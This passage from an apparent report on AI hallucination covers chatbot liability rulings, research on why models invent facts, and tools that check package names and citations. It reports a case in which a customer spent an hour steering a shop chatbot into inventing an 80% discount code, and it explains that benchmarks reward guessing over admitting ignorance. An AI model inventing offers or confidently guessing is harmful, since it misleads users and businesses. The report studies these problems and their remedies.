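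The court then said that a careful provider must keep out illegal content, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with more direct warnings where a lot is at stake, and use the industry's standard accuracy measures. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in Song and Wu's report that providers must actually keep out illegal content but need only make reasonable efforts to ensure accuracy. This developer had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen, and had used retrieval, and the court found it not at fault.

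Liang also failed to show any loss. He said he had missed a chance to apply to the university and had spent money checking the facts and pursuing the case, but gave no evidence of either. The court found that the error had not materially affected his decision about where to apply. Neither side appealed.

Since Liang could not prove a loss, he would have lost his case even if the developer had been careless. CTILS therefore leaves open what happens when a hallucination does real harm. The summaries are clearer about the court's attitude to users. Xiao Wan, a presiding judge there, wrote alongside the report that the public should use these systems as aids to writing and looking things up, and check their output against several sources. This is close to the duty that courts place on lawyers, but applied to the general public.

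### The 80% discount code

The Hangzhou court's point about representatives matters because many lawyers would turn to the law on people who act for a company. Normally a company must honour a deal made by its representative only if it gave that person the power to make it (*actual authority*). The exception is *apparent authority*, where the company's own behaviour leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the representative has that power. The company must then honour the deal even if it had privately forbidden the representative to make it. For example, a shop that puts someone behind the till can't cancel a sale by revealing that it had told them not to sell anything. The impression must come from the company, so a stranger who merely claims to work there does not bind it.

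Hinojosa argues that a customer-service chatbot meets this test because the company gives it an official role and a branded window on its website. She applies the doctrine to a case described on Reddit in February 2026 by a small British business owner who used a chatbot to answer questions outside working hours. One customer spent about an hour steering the conversation to percentages and hypothetical orders, and the chatbot made up a discount code for 25% off, later raised to 80%. The customer placed an order worth more than £8,000 and threatened to go to the small claims court if the business did not honour the code, according to KOCPC. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit. No court ruled on the dispute, and the facts come only from the owner.

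The customer would probably have had a weak claim. Few people would believe that a shop lets its night-time helpdesk give 80% off, and someone who has spent an hour pushing the offer up has particular reason to doubt it. The shop's checkout had also rejected the code because it didn't exist, but the customer paid the deposit anyway and typed the code into the order comments. A first-time customer offered 10% off in answer to a simple question would have a much stronger claim. The judges in Hamm did not have to decide whether a company must answer for falsehoods that a user provokes with slanted questions, because the questions about the two doctors were neutral.

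The legal theory also affects how much a business owes. A claim for misrepresentation aims to put customers back where they would have been without the false statement, and returning the deposit did roughly that. Under apparent authority, the business would have had to supply more than £8,000 worth of goods at a fifth of the price. Hinojosa would rule out boilerplate disclaimers as a defence, which makes a strict test of reasonable reliance more important. Without one, a business could owe large sums to anyone who kept pressing its chatbot until it produced a favourable offer.

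It is also uncertain whether a program can have apparent authority. Hinojosa thinks courts can apply the doctrine without treating AI as a legal person, but the Hangzhou court held that an AI cannot be a representative because it is not a legal person. The Canadian and German decisions avoided the problem by treating the chatbot's words as the company's own. That is enough to make a company responsible for a false statement, but it is unclear whether it also makes an invented offer binding.

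### Why the outcomes differ

Air Canada's and Aesthetify's chatbots answered questions about their own companies, which held the authoritative record and could have checked the answers against it. The developer in Hangzhou had no such record of university campuses or of the many other things its users might ask about. This difference explains why the court excused the false campus, but not why it excused the promise, which concerned the developer's own money.

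Liang could not enforce the promise because he had not relied on it. He already thought the app was wrong when it offered to compensate him, and his only response to the offer was to sue. Moffatt, by contrast, believed the chatbot's answer and bought two tickets. If an app had promised Liang a refund and he had then paid for a subscription, the Hangzhou court would have had a harder case.

The legal difference is smaller than it looks. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Canadian and German rulings may be part of a trend towards "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for their chatbots' statements. That fairly describes the Hamm court's order to stop, which did not depend on fault. But Rivers asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care, much as the Hangzhou court did with the developer. The Chinese company presented evidence of its warnings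 and technical measures, while Air Canada presented none. An airline with good test records might do better, but it would still have to explain why a customer should doubt its own website.

It is also unclear how far US courts will follow. DLA Piper knew of no similar US decision as of June 2026. A California law passed in 2025 bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable and whether someone else was partly at fault.

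The Munich ruling shows that offering a general-purpose system does not always protect a company from liability. Google had no record of which publishers were honest, just as the Hangzhou developer had no record of campuses. But unlike users who read a warning and believe the answer anyway, the publishers were the subject of the false statement, and they could not have stopped other people from reading it by checking the answer themselves.

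Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who did the research in *Mata*, would have had a much harder time than Moffatt if he had sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. ChatGPT misled him about court decisions, but OpenAI keeps no authoritative record of those, and he had a professional duty to look them up.

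## The view that models should be built not to invent

Fines and compensation don't change the model, so it can invent the same case or refund rule for the next person who asks. Many AI researchers think the problem should be fixed in the model itself or in the software that runs it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an influential account of the problem, argues that the first stage of training makes some false statements likely, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

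### Facts that appear only once

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer fits the model to a huge body of text so that it assigns high probabilities to the kind of thing people write. Kalai and colleagues ask what errors this would produce even if every sentence in the text were true. A model that has seen enough text rarely misspells, because spelling follows patterns. But birthdays follow no pattern, so nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

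The formal argument compares writing statements with judging them. Suppose someone mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and treats the model as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a certain cutoff. The model will misjudge some of them. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − miscalibration.

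Each birthday has many possible wrong dates, so the ratio of valid to false statements is small. Pretraining tends to shrink miscalibration, which is the gap between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text. A model cannot judge a birthday it has never seen, so it often judges wrongly and must often write wrong dates.

The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text helps estimate how often a pretrained model will be wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. When many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all, so the share of items seen once estimates how much the sample missed. Capital cities appear often, and models rarely get them wrong.

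This explains invented birthdays better than invented references. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues acknowledge that articles and books are usually mentioned in several places, such as their authors' web pages and CVs. Few of them should be one-offs, yet models are notorious for inventing references. They suggest this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Some invented package names may have another cause. Churilov suggests that tutorials and posts often call a package by an informal name, which models from several companies then learn as if it were the real one.

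### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to make them more truthful. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests work against this. They examined ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth may score it lower than a fairly good answer containing invented facts. With this kind of marking, a guess never scores worse than "I don't know" and sometimes scores better.

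Two OpenAI models show the effect. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini is the better model by accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. If each right answer added a point and each wrong answer subtracted one, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2.

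Kalai and colleagues would set the penalty according to how sure the model ought to be before it answers. The examiner picks a threshold *t* between 0 and 1 and states it in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

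which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*.

With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3, and the later version uses 3.) At 60% confidence, a model's expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it does better to decline. Under ordinary marking, its expected score would be +0.6 from answering and 0 from declining, so it should guess. At 80% confidence, its expected score from answering under the new rule is +0.2, so it should answer.

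How confident a model should be before it answers depends on its use. A legal research tool needs a high threshold, because an invented case does far more harm than no answer. An airline that must pay for its chatbot's errors also has a reason to want a cautious model, so liability could support this approach.

The 2026 version tests whether the rule would change what developers prefer. Kalai and colleagues added a simple safeguard to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5: the model answers each question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and declines if they don't. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard seemed to make every model worse. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, fell from 49% to 42%. But when the question included a marking scheme equivalent to losing a point for each error, the safeguard improved all four models' scores, and GPT-5's average rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

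This supports the claim about incentives, since a developer trying to maximize the headline score would drop the safeguard under one scheme and keep it under the other. But nobody trained a model under the new rule, so the experiment can't show how much less such a model would invent. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that tests do not directly cause hallucinations, though most encourage guessing.

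Telling a model the penalty for a mistake is not enough either. At stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models were so overconfident that they scored below zero without the safeguard, and they would have done better to decline every question. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a threshold. A lawyer who asks for supporting cases, for example, doesn't say how heavily to weigh a wrong one against a right one.

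### How models recognise names

A model can decline to answer at the right moments only if something inside it distinguishes the names it has learned about from those it hasn't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in Google's small Gemma 2 models and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong.

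They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components. Some components in the middle layers were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. The Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" activated a known-name component, while "Turquoise Submarine" activated an unknown-name component.

When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name component, the smallest Gemma model declined almost every question about unknown names, and even a question about a famous player. When they strengthened the known-name component, it made up facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The unknown-name component seems to work partly by weakening the parts of the model that retrieve facts about a name.

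So at least some models contain information that a developer could use to make them decline. The effects were weaker in the larger models tested, and all the models tested are now small and old. The names were also already in the question, whereas in *Mata* ChatGPT came up with the case names itself. A signal like this might have been more useful when Schwartz later asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real.

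### Retrieval

Retrieval gives the model the facts so that it doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. The software turns the user's request into a search, fetches passages from a collection such as a case-law database or a company's policy pages, and adds them to the prompt. The model can then copy a case name or a refund deadline from the passages.

A model given retrieved passages still picks its words by probability, and nothing forces it to stay within those passages. If the search finds nothing useful, the model has to decline or guess, and Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary marking rewards guessing here too. The search can also return a false passage, as a search of Westlaw or Lexis could have done while they held the text of *Varghese*. The developer in the Hangzhou case had used retrieval, and the clinic in Hamm said its chatbot drew only on the clinic's own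 website, yet both systems gave false answers.

In *PackMonitor*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared retrieval with other remedies for invented package names. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote coding requests designed to draw out invented names, in 1,000 rounds for each model tested. To test retrieval, the researchers added real package names to the prompt. To test self-checking, they asked the model to verify its answer and correct any errors. The table shows the share of recommended packages that did not exist on PyPI, the main registry for Python. The last column is for the researchers' own method, also called PackMonitor.

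| Model | Unmodified | Retrieval | Self-checking | PackMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.39% | 5.77% | 7.55% | 0% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 6.27% | 5.94% | 3.98% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.25% | 3.33% | 1.95% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.93% | 4.79% | 3.93% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.71% | 5.15% | 4.22% | 0% |

Retrieval helped DeepSeek-Coder noticeably and the others little or not at all. The share of answers with at least one invented package rose from 6.4% to 7.1% for one Llama model and from 8.2% to 9.0% for the other. Liu and colleagues suspect that the added names made the models overconfident, but they didn't test this. Retrieval also made responses take 10% to 70% longer.

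Self-checking, which resembles Schwartz asking ChatGPT to confirm a case it had supplied, worked more consistently but never removed all the invented names. Combining it with retrieval cut CodeLlama's rate of invented names to 1.3%, but also made the model less helpful, as it recommended only 231 packages, down from 1,004.

These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the test gave them only a list of names. Many current products can search several times and read what they find, so the figures show that retrieval can fail, but not how often it fails today.

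### Allowing only names on a list

PackMonitor makes it impossible for the model to write an unlisted package name in an installation command. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and picks one. PackMonitor intervenes between the scoring and the picking:

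1. It follows the output until the model writes an installation command, such as `pip install`.
2. Once a package name begins, it works out which tokens would keep the name so far identical to the beginning of at least one name on the list.
3. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which gives that token a probability of zero.
4. It lets the name end only if the complete name is on the list.

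If the list held only *numpy*, *pandas* and *pillow*, the model could continue from "p" towards *pandas* or *pillow*, but from "pa" only towards *pandas*. The real list was PyPI's, with 706,618 names. Preparing a list of about that size for quick lookup takes more than four seconds, so PackMonitor does it once and saves the result, which then loads in under a tenth of a second.

The zeros in the table follow from the design, because the test counts names missing from the list and the program blocks exactly those names. They confirm that the software works as intended. Responses took 7% to 28% longer, a modest delay of about 0.6 seconds at most. Scores on HumanEval, a standard test of writing short functions, did not change for any of the five models. This is unsurprising, since PackMonitor acts only on installation commands, which such tasks rarely need.

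A more serious concern is that PackMonitor might replace some invented packages with unsuitable real ones. When the model starts to write an invented name, PackMonitor steers it to a real name that begins the same way, and that package may do something quite different. An invented name normally makes the installation fail, so the programmer notices, but an unsuitable real package installs without an error. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a valid package may still not work with the rest of the code, but they did not measure how often the replacement suited the task.

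The guarantee is also narrow. The version they tested checks only `pip install` commands, so it misses names in the files where many projects list their packages, and nobody has tested it on agents that build software from start to finish. It needs the model's token scores, which people who use a model through a company's website generally can't access, so in most cases the company would have to install it.

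### Training a model to drop invented names

In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) changed the model itself with a method they call adaptive unlearning. Ordinary unlearning removes known items, such as private data, from a model. Nobody can list in advance every package name a model might invent, so the researchers had the model produce its own training material.

They started with 20 coding requests that had drawn both real and invented package names from the model. The model writes code for each request and then says which packages it needs. A program checks each name against a saved copy of PyPI's list and sorts the tokens into real names, invented names and everything else. Training then minimises a weighted sum:

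1.00 × loss on real names + 1.25 × loss on invented names + 1.00 × loss on everything else.

The loss falls as the model makes real names more likely and invented names less likely. The pressure on an invented name eases as its probability drops, which helps avoid damaging the rest of the model. The last term in the loss keeps other text close to what the model wrote before. In an early version without this term, the model's coding ability suffered badly.

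The model trains on each batch of answers several times before it writes new ones. With one pass per batch, 13.8% of the names were still invented, compared with 4.0% with 14 passes. When a request stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it so that it doesn't learn to avoid inventing names only for particular wordings. The rate fell to 3.9% with six rewordings of each request but rose to 6.3% with ten.

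In the main test, the share of invented names fell from 21.2% to 2.6% for a DeepSeek-Coder model with 7 billion parameters, and from 27.8% to 6.1% for one with 16 billion. The starting rates are high because the researchers chose requests that tend to make models invent names. The method both encourages real names and discourages invented ones. With only one of these, the smaller model still invented about 12% of names.

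Each of the 40 test requests was a rewording of one of the 20 the model had trained on. The result shows that the training carries over to new wordings, but it is much weaker evidence about new tasks, which matter more to a programmer.

The method had mixed effects on coding ability. The smaller model's average score on four coding tests rose from 67.0% to 68.6%, while the larger model's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. The smaller model's ordinary code changed very little. But its responses to general instructions changed more than two-thirds as much as its answers about packages, by a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, even though Spracklen and colleagues call the method surgical. Some earlier attempts did much worse. Liu and colleagues report that simply retraining a DeepSeek-Coder model on examples without invented names lowered its HumanEval score from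 72.6% to 45.7%.

A developer could use both methods, but researchers disagree about their merits. Liu and colleagues object that retraining never eliminates invented names, and that attackers can exploit those that remain. Spracklen and colleagues reply that filtering names during use leaves the model's tendency to invent unchanged, slows down every response and needs constant access to a list. They add that a model asked to try again may invent another name, though this doesn't apply to PackMonitor, which never lets the model finish an invented name. Retraining builds the protection into the model, so it helps even when nobody has set up a filter.

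### Is some invention unavoidable?

Some researchers argue that language models will always hallucinate. Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, had proved in 2024 that calibrated models must do so. If that held for every model, developers could reduce hallucination but not eliminate it.

Kalai and colleagues reply that the result covers pretrained models and others that stay calibrated to their training text. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and answered "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would not be calibrated in the sense of the proof, because it would give that answer far more often than the answer appears in its training text. Later training can also make a language model decline to answer more often.

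The 2024 proof also defines truth unusually. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the proof counts anything the source documents could contain as a "fact", so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The proof is therefore a poor guide to how often a model must invent a court case.

Avoiding invention can mean withholding valid answers, though. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. In practice, models often avoid invention by not answering. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini on SimpleQA, but gave no answer to 63% of the questions. Some users would find that unhelpful and switch to a model that guesses.

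Kalai and colleagues argue that some questions have no available answer, however capable the model, so learning more will not be enough to stop models needing to guess. If no decision supports a lawyer's argument, for example, a model asked for one can answer correctly only by saying that none exists.

### Lists that go out of date

PackMonitor and adaptive unlearning both treat a list as authoritative, so they accept any name on it, including one that an attacker has registered, and reject real packages that are missing from it. People keep publishing new packages, so an old list soon has gaps. Churilov first checked names against lists from 2025, then checked the registries directly in November 2026. Of the names first counted as invented, 161 belonged to packages that already existed when the models wrote those names. A program that enforced the old lists would have stopped the models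 from recommending any of these packages.

Liu and colleagues reply that an operator can update the list regularly and add a company's private packages. This is quick with PackMonitor, since preparing the whole of PyPI takes only seconds. Adaptive unlearning is harder to correct, because if the saved list lacked a real package, the model has learned to avoid that package's name and needs more training to undo this.

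## The view that every artifact should be looked up before it is used

Lawyers who know the rules still cite invented cases in court filings, and models still invent some package names after retraining. Some researchers and publishers therefore want artifacts to be checked automatically for existence when they are used. A court's filing system, a journal's submission system, a package installer or a support desk would look up each artifact in the authoritative record and hold back any that wasn't there.

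Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, came to this view through his own mistake. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked every reference because he knew that chatbots invent them. The journal's editor still queried one, and it turned out to be invented, he said in an interview republished by the Chinese news site Huxiu. Topaz later led the audit that found invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers. He and his co-authors want publishers to check references automatically before peer review, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

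### What a lookup involves

Packages are the easiest to look up. A program can send a name to PyPI and immediately get back either a 404 error or the package's public description. Installers already do this. Nesbitt, who popularised the term slopsquatting, writes that people rarely check a name beyond seeing whether the package installs, and a slopsquatted package does install.

No single list covers every court decision, and the best databases, Westlaw and Lexis, charge for access. The main free alternative in the United States is CourtListener, run by the non-profit Free Law Project. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains that anyone can paste in a citation and go to the case. Developers can submit a whole brief to a service that compares the brief's citations with more than 18 million others and flags the ones it can't find. Lawyers can also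 connect CourtListener to an AI assistant, which then searches for real cases while it writes. To learn whether a later court has overturned a decision, they still need a citator, which tracks how courts have treated each case and usually requires a paid subscription. Records from state courts, which hear most US cases, are also patchier than federal ones. A failed search may therefore mean that the case is invented or only that the database lacks it.

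Scholarly references are spread over many databases, including Crossref, which holds publishers' records of their articles, and PubMed, which covers medicine. None is complete, and some of their records are wrong. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, the most common problem was references that differed between the publisher's data and the printed paper.

A company policy has no outside record, so only the company can run the check. The chatbot also usually states the policy in its own words, so a program must compare their meaning with the official text, which is closer to a support check than a lookup. Air Canada's chatbot linked to a real page that contradicted its answer, so a test of whether the page existed would have found nothing wrong. A lookup works better when the promise is a code, such as the invented discount code that the British shop's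 checkout rejected.

### A reference checker

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCiteChecker*, describe a free program that checks a paper's references in four steps:

1. It reads the PDF, finds the reference list and rejoins entries that a line or page break has split.
2. A small model labels the parts of each entry, such as author, title and journal, and the program keeps the title.
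3. The program compares the title with those in three databases: arXiv, DBLP, which covers computer science, and the ACL Anthology, which covers research on language and computing.
4. If no title is at least 90% similar, it flags the reference and can highlight it in the PDF for a person to examine.

The program measures similarity by counting the single characters that must be changed, added or deleted to turn one title into the other. A title of 80 characters can differ by eight characters and still match, which allows for typing errors. The program runs on an ordinary laptop without sending an unpublished paper anywhere. It took about seven seconds per paper on a recent MacBook and at most 35 on the slowest computer tested.

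Sakai and colleagues match titles because the names of authors and journals are often abbreviated. But this lets through references that combine a real title with invented authors. Of the 30 references that *Testing Our Foundations* judged to be hallucinated, 17 paired a real title with false details, including at least some invented authors.

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested this program and four others on 104 references they had checked by hand. The 33 faulty references included real works cited with wrong details and works they could not find.

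| Program | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed nearly half of the faulty references. RefChecker missed only one but flagged about half of the sound ones. Badalova and Mayr blame misread PDFs, gaps in the databases and incomplete records, among other things.

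Developers' own figures can look far better. *AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (2025) reports that its system wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of references and checked a 916-reference thesis in 90 minutes. Badalova and Mayr tested only three documents, so their percentages are rough, but they had no tool of their own to promote. Using a general-purpose model instead of a dedicated checker may not help. The Decoder reports that in tests of another checker, CiteAudit, models such as GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of the legitimate citations, although GPT-5.2 is now old.

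### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a much more accurate check can produce mostly false alarms, because real references far outnumber invented ones. Suppose a publisher checks 100,000 references, of which 100 are invented. If the check catches 95% of the invented ones and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones, it will flag 95 invented references and 999 real ones.

- Correct flags: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alarms: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999
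- Total flags: 1,094

Only about 9% of the flags are right, and the check misses five invented references. If 1,000 of the references were invented instead, the same check would raise 950 correct flags and 990 false alarms, so about half of its flags would be right.

This is why a checker's flags tend to be more reliable when a chatbot has written the whole list. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested references supplied by language models. A second model searched the web for 75 references that a checker had called invented and found that only eight were real.

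The check in the example still saves a lot of work. If a person needs five minutes to look up a reference, checking the 1,094 flagged references takes about 91 hours, compared with more than 8,300 hours for the whole set. But a publisher that automatically rejected papers with flagged references would be acting on about ten real references for every invented one. At the false-alarm rate HalluCiteChecker had in Badalova and Mayr's test, the check would produce about 28,000 false alarms, which would take more than 2,300 hours to examine.

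Topaz called false alarms the hardest technical problem in his audit. His team checked about 97 million references, so wrongly flagging 0.1% of them would have produced about 97,000 false alarms, more than the roughly 4,000 invented references it reported. The team added several filters, and CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that 91% of the final flags were correct.

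A researcher who skips such filters can badly overstate the problem, as İlter (2026) admits the first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* did. That version reported that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys of AI research could not be traced, and attributed this to hallucination. On a second look, none of the 939 citations behind that figure was fabricated. Among other errors, the program that checked them had copied stray text into the identifiers it looked up. A new check, which included searching by hand, found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Nine of those were in papers from which the first program had extracted no citations.

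### Two package checkers

In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a checker for small models that programmers run themselves. It has two layers: a lookup and a judgement about whether a registered package looks suspicious.

1. The checker collects package names from the model's code.
2. It looks up each name on PyPI. If the name is missing, it consults a list of 24 packages that code refers to by one name and PyPI lists under another. If the name isn't on that list either, it flags it.
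3. If the package exists, a classifier examines ten features, such as the length of the name, the number of maintainers and whether the package links to GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. It flags packages that look suspicious.
4. After a flag, the model writes the code again with more randomness. If the second attempt also fails, a larger model takes over, and if that fails too, the programmer gets a warning not to install the package.

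Raj and Sahu tried it on 300 coding requests, about a third of them designed to draw out invented names. The smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced code with nothing flagged on the first attempt for 186 requests. Retries and a larger Llama model raised the total to 228, or 76%. The larger model produced unflagged code for only 14 of the 85 requests it received, partly because the two models often invented the same names.

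Much of the work went into removing false alarms. In an early version, the smaller model ran out of attempts on 55 of 70 requests. After Raj and Sahu improved how the checker read code and added the list of alternative names, the model ran out on 18 of 60. One user had found that the checker treated the "and" in an instruction to install three packages as a package name.

Of the checker's 179 flags, 90 were for packages that exist on PyPI. Raj and Sahu's list of flagged names shows that 54 of these 90 flags came from six names that correct code uses to import real packages. *PIL*, the import name for the popular image library Pillow, accounts for 36 of them. The list of 24 alternatives doesn't prevent these flags, because the checker consults it only when a name is missing from PyPI. The 54 flags were false alarms unless the code included an instruction to install a package under one of these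 names. This casts doubt on Raj and Sahu's conclusion that half of the invented names were already registered as poor-quality lookalikes, which a simple lookup would miss.

A simple rule that flags packages with neither a listed maintainer nor a GitHub link worked about as well as the full classifier, which combines 400 decision trees. Raj and Sahu acknowledge that legitimate new packages would look suspicious for months.

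*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) handles doubtful cases by giving each flag a probability of being correct. A name missing from PyPI starts at 98%, as if the rule had been right in 98 of 100 past cases. A package registered within the past 180 days that names no author starts at 30%, as if the rule had been right in three of ten. The result of each investigated flag is added to these counts, so ten false alarms in a row would lower the 30% to three of 20, or 15%. A company could block anything above 90% and have a person review anything between 20% and 90%.

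The starting figures were not measured, and Hillah and colleagues describe the 30% as engineering judgement. They tested the detector on 1,734 pieces of code from six models. The 1,134 written for realistic requests contained no invented packages, perhaps because those requests mostly involved well-known libraries. Of the 600 written for requests about obscure or made-up libraries, 244 contained an invented package. The rules for suspicious packages added only ten flags, all for two real packages named in the requests. Hillah and colleagues say both may be legitimate.

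So neither study shows that its second layer can distinguish a malicious package from a new or obscure one. The lookup takes little effort and is reliable as long as it allows for alternative names. Showing a probability seems a sensible way to handle packages that pass the lookup, because a programmer can investigate a 30% warning without the installation being blocked.

### Who uses automatic checks

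Academic conferences have gone furthest. ACL, a leading conference on language and computing, automatically checked the final versions of papers it had accepted for 2026, and senior organisers then examined every flagged citation by hand. They confirmed that more than 100 papers cited nonexistent works and rejected those papers, although some authors might already have booked travel. ACL later decided that these papers must go through the normal resubmission process. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, also rejects papers with hallucinated references.

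Publishers are adding checks more gradually. In *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* (林, 2026), Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of The Lancet, says the journal's system flags references that it cannot find in databases when a paper is submitted. Editors will reject a paper over inappropriate hallucinated references even after accepting it. But she warns that current tools do not reliably catch the most realistic fakes. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends papers with worrying references back to their authors and usually rejects a paper if such references make up more than a small share of the total. PLOS was still considering its options in May 2026.

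More journals may soon be able to check citations through software they already use. In September 2026 Silverchair, which runs the submission system ScholarOne, agreed to build in a citation checker called Veracity, according to *Grounded AI Partners with Silverchair to Bring Veracity's Citation Analysis* (Hansen, 2026). Nature (2026) had worked with Veracity's maker to analyse more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers.

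Courts have mostly told people to do the checking. The Tenth Circuit now requires human review of every filing that uses AI (Henderson, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, 2026). Connecticut's state courts require filers to verify AI-generated citations independently (Law360, *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*), and a committee advising Pennsylvania's supreme court is considering a similar duty (Altoona Mirror, *State may require court filers to verify AI citations*, 2026). Courts have reason to be cautious about a filter, because a false alarm on the day of a deadline could make someone lose their case.

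Lawyers and researchers can still run the checks themselves. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a new program for lawyers. Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a public database of court decisions about AI errors, built another, PelAIkan. It found at least two invented citations in a brief from a Kansas case where the court had not established whether the brief contained any. A federal court in Montana instead ordered a litigant to file paper copies of every authority cited.

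In software, the most common check is still for the person installing a package to look it up first. Registries can also tighten their rules on names. Clojars, the main registry for the Clojure language, once let people register almost any name without verification, but according to Nesbitt it has since become stricter.

### Cost, missing works and honest authors

The computing needed to look up citations costs very little. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) describes RefChecker, which searches several databases and then looks on the web for any reference it could not find. Scanning one conference cost about four cents per paper. The paper's scans also suggest that human reviewers miss many invented references, since roughly one in twenty papers at two major 2025 conferences had at least two that were probably invented.

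The larger burden is the time people spend reviewing flagged references. Checking by hand can also be difficult, according to *Testing Our Foundations*, because many hallucinated references mix real and invented details. A publisher can shift some of this work to authors by asking them for a link to the source or a copy of it, which anyone who has read the source can supply quickly.

A more serious objection is that databases do not cover all scholarship equally. A checker that relies on three databases of mainly scientific and technical papers will flag many real works in history or law. Older books and non-English articles are probably at particular risk of being flagged, although Badalova and Mayr did not report results by age or language. Searching more databases reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* therefore recommends manual review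 after a failed lookup, and never automatic rejection. Sakai and colleagues would also let authors answer a flag with documents, and have authors and reviewers use the same version of the database so that both get the same result.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the penalty. GPTZero, which supplies the checker for the language-technology conference EMNLP, says that a single unverifiable reference may lead to rejection and that all the authors may be barred from the 2026 and 2027 conferences. Topaz thinks even invented references are often honest mistakes. He told Retraction Watch that 91% of the affected papers in his audit had only one or two, and that a correction may be fairer than a retraction when the references are incidental to the findings. Two former editors of leading medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, would retract every affected paper, partly to make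 other authors more careful.

Their argument assumes that the reference does not exist, but a failed search alone does not prove that. Before rejecting a paper, ACL's organisers confirmed that each flagged reference did not exist. A conference that punishes authors for "unverifiable" references should do the same, or it will penalise people for citing real books that are missing from its databases.

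## The view that misused real sources matter more than invented ones

Some scholars think misused real sources do more harm than invented ones, and that invented references get too much attention. A reference to a real source can still mislead, and confirming that the source exists doesn't involve checking its content.

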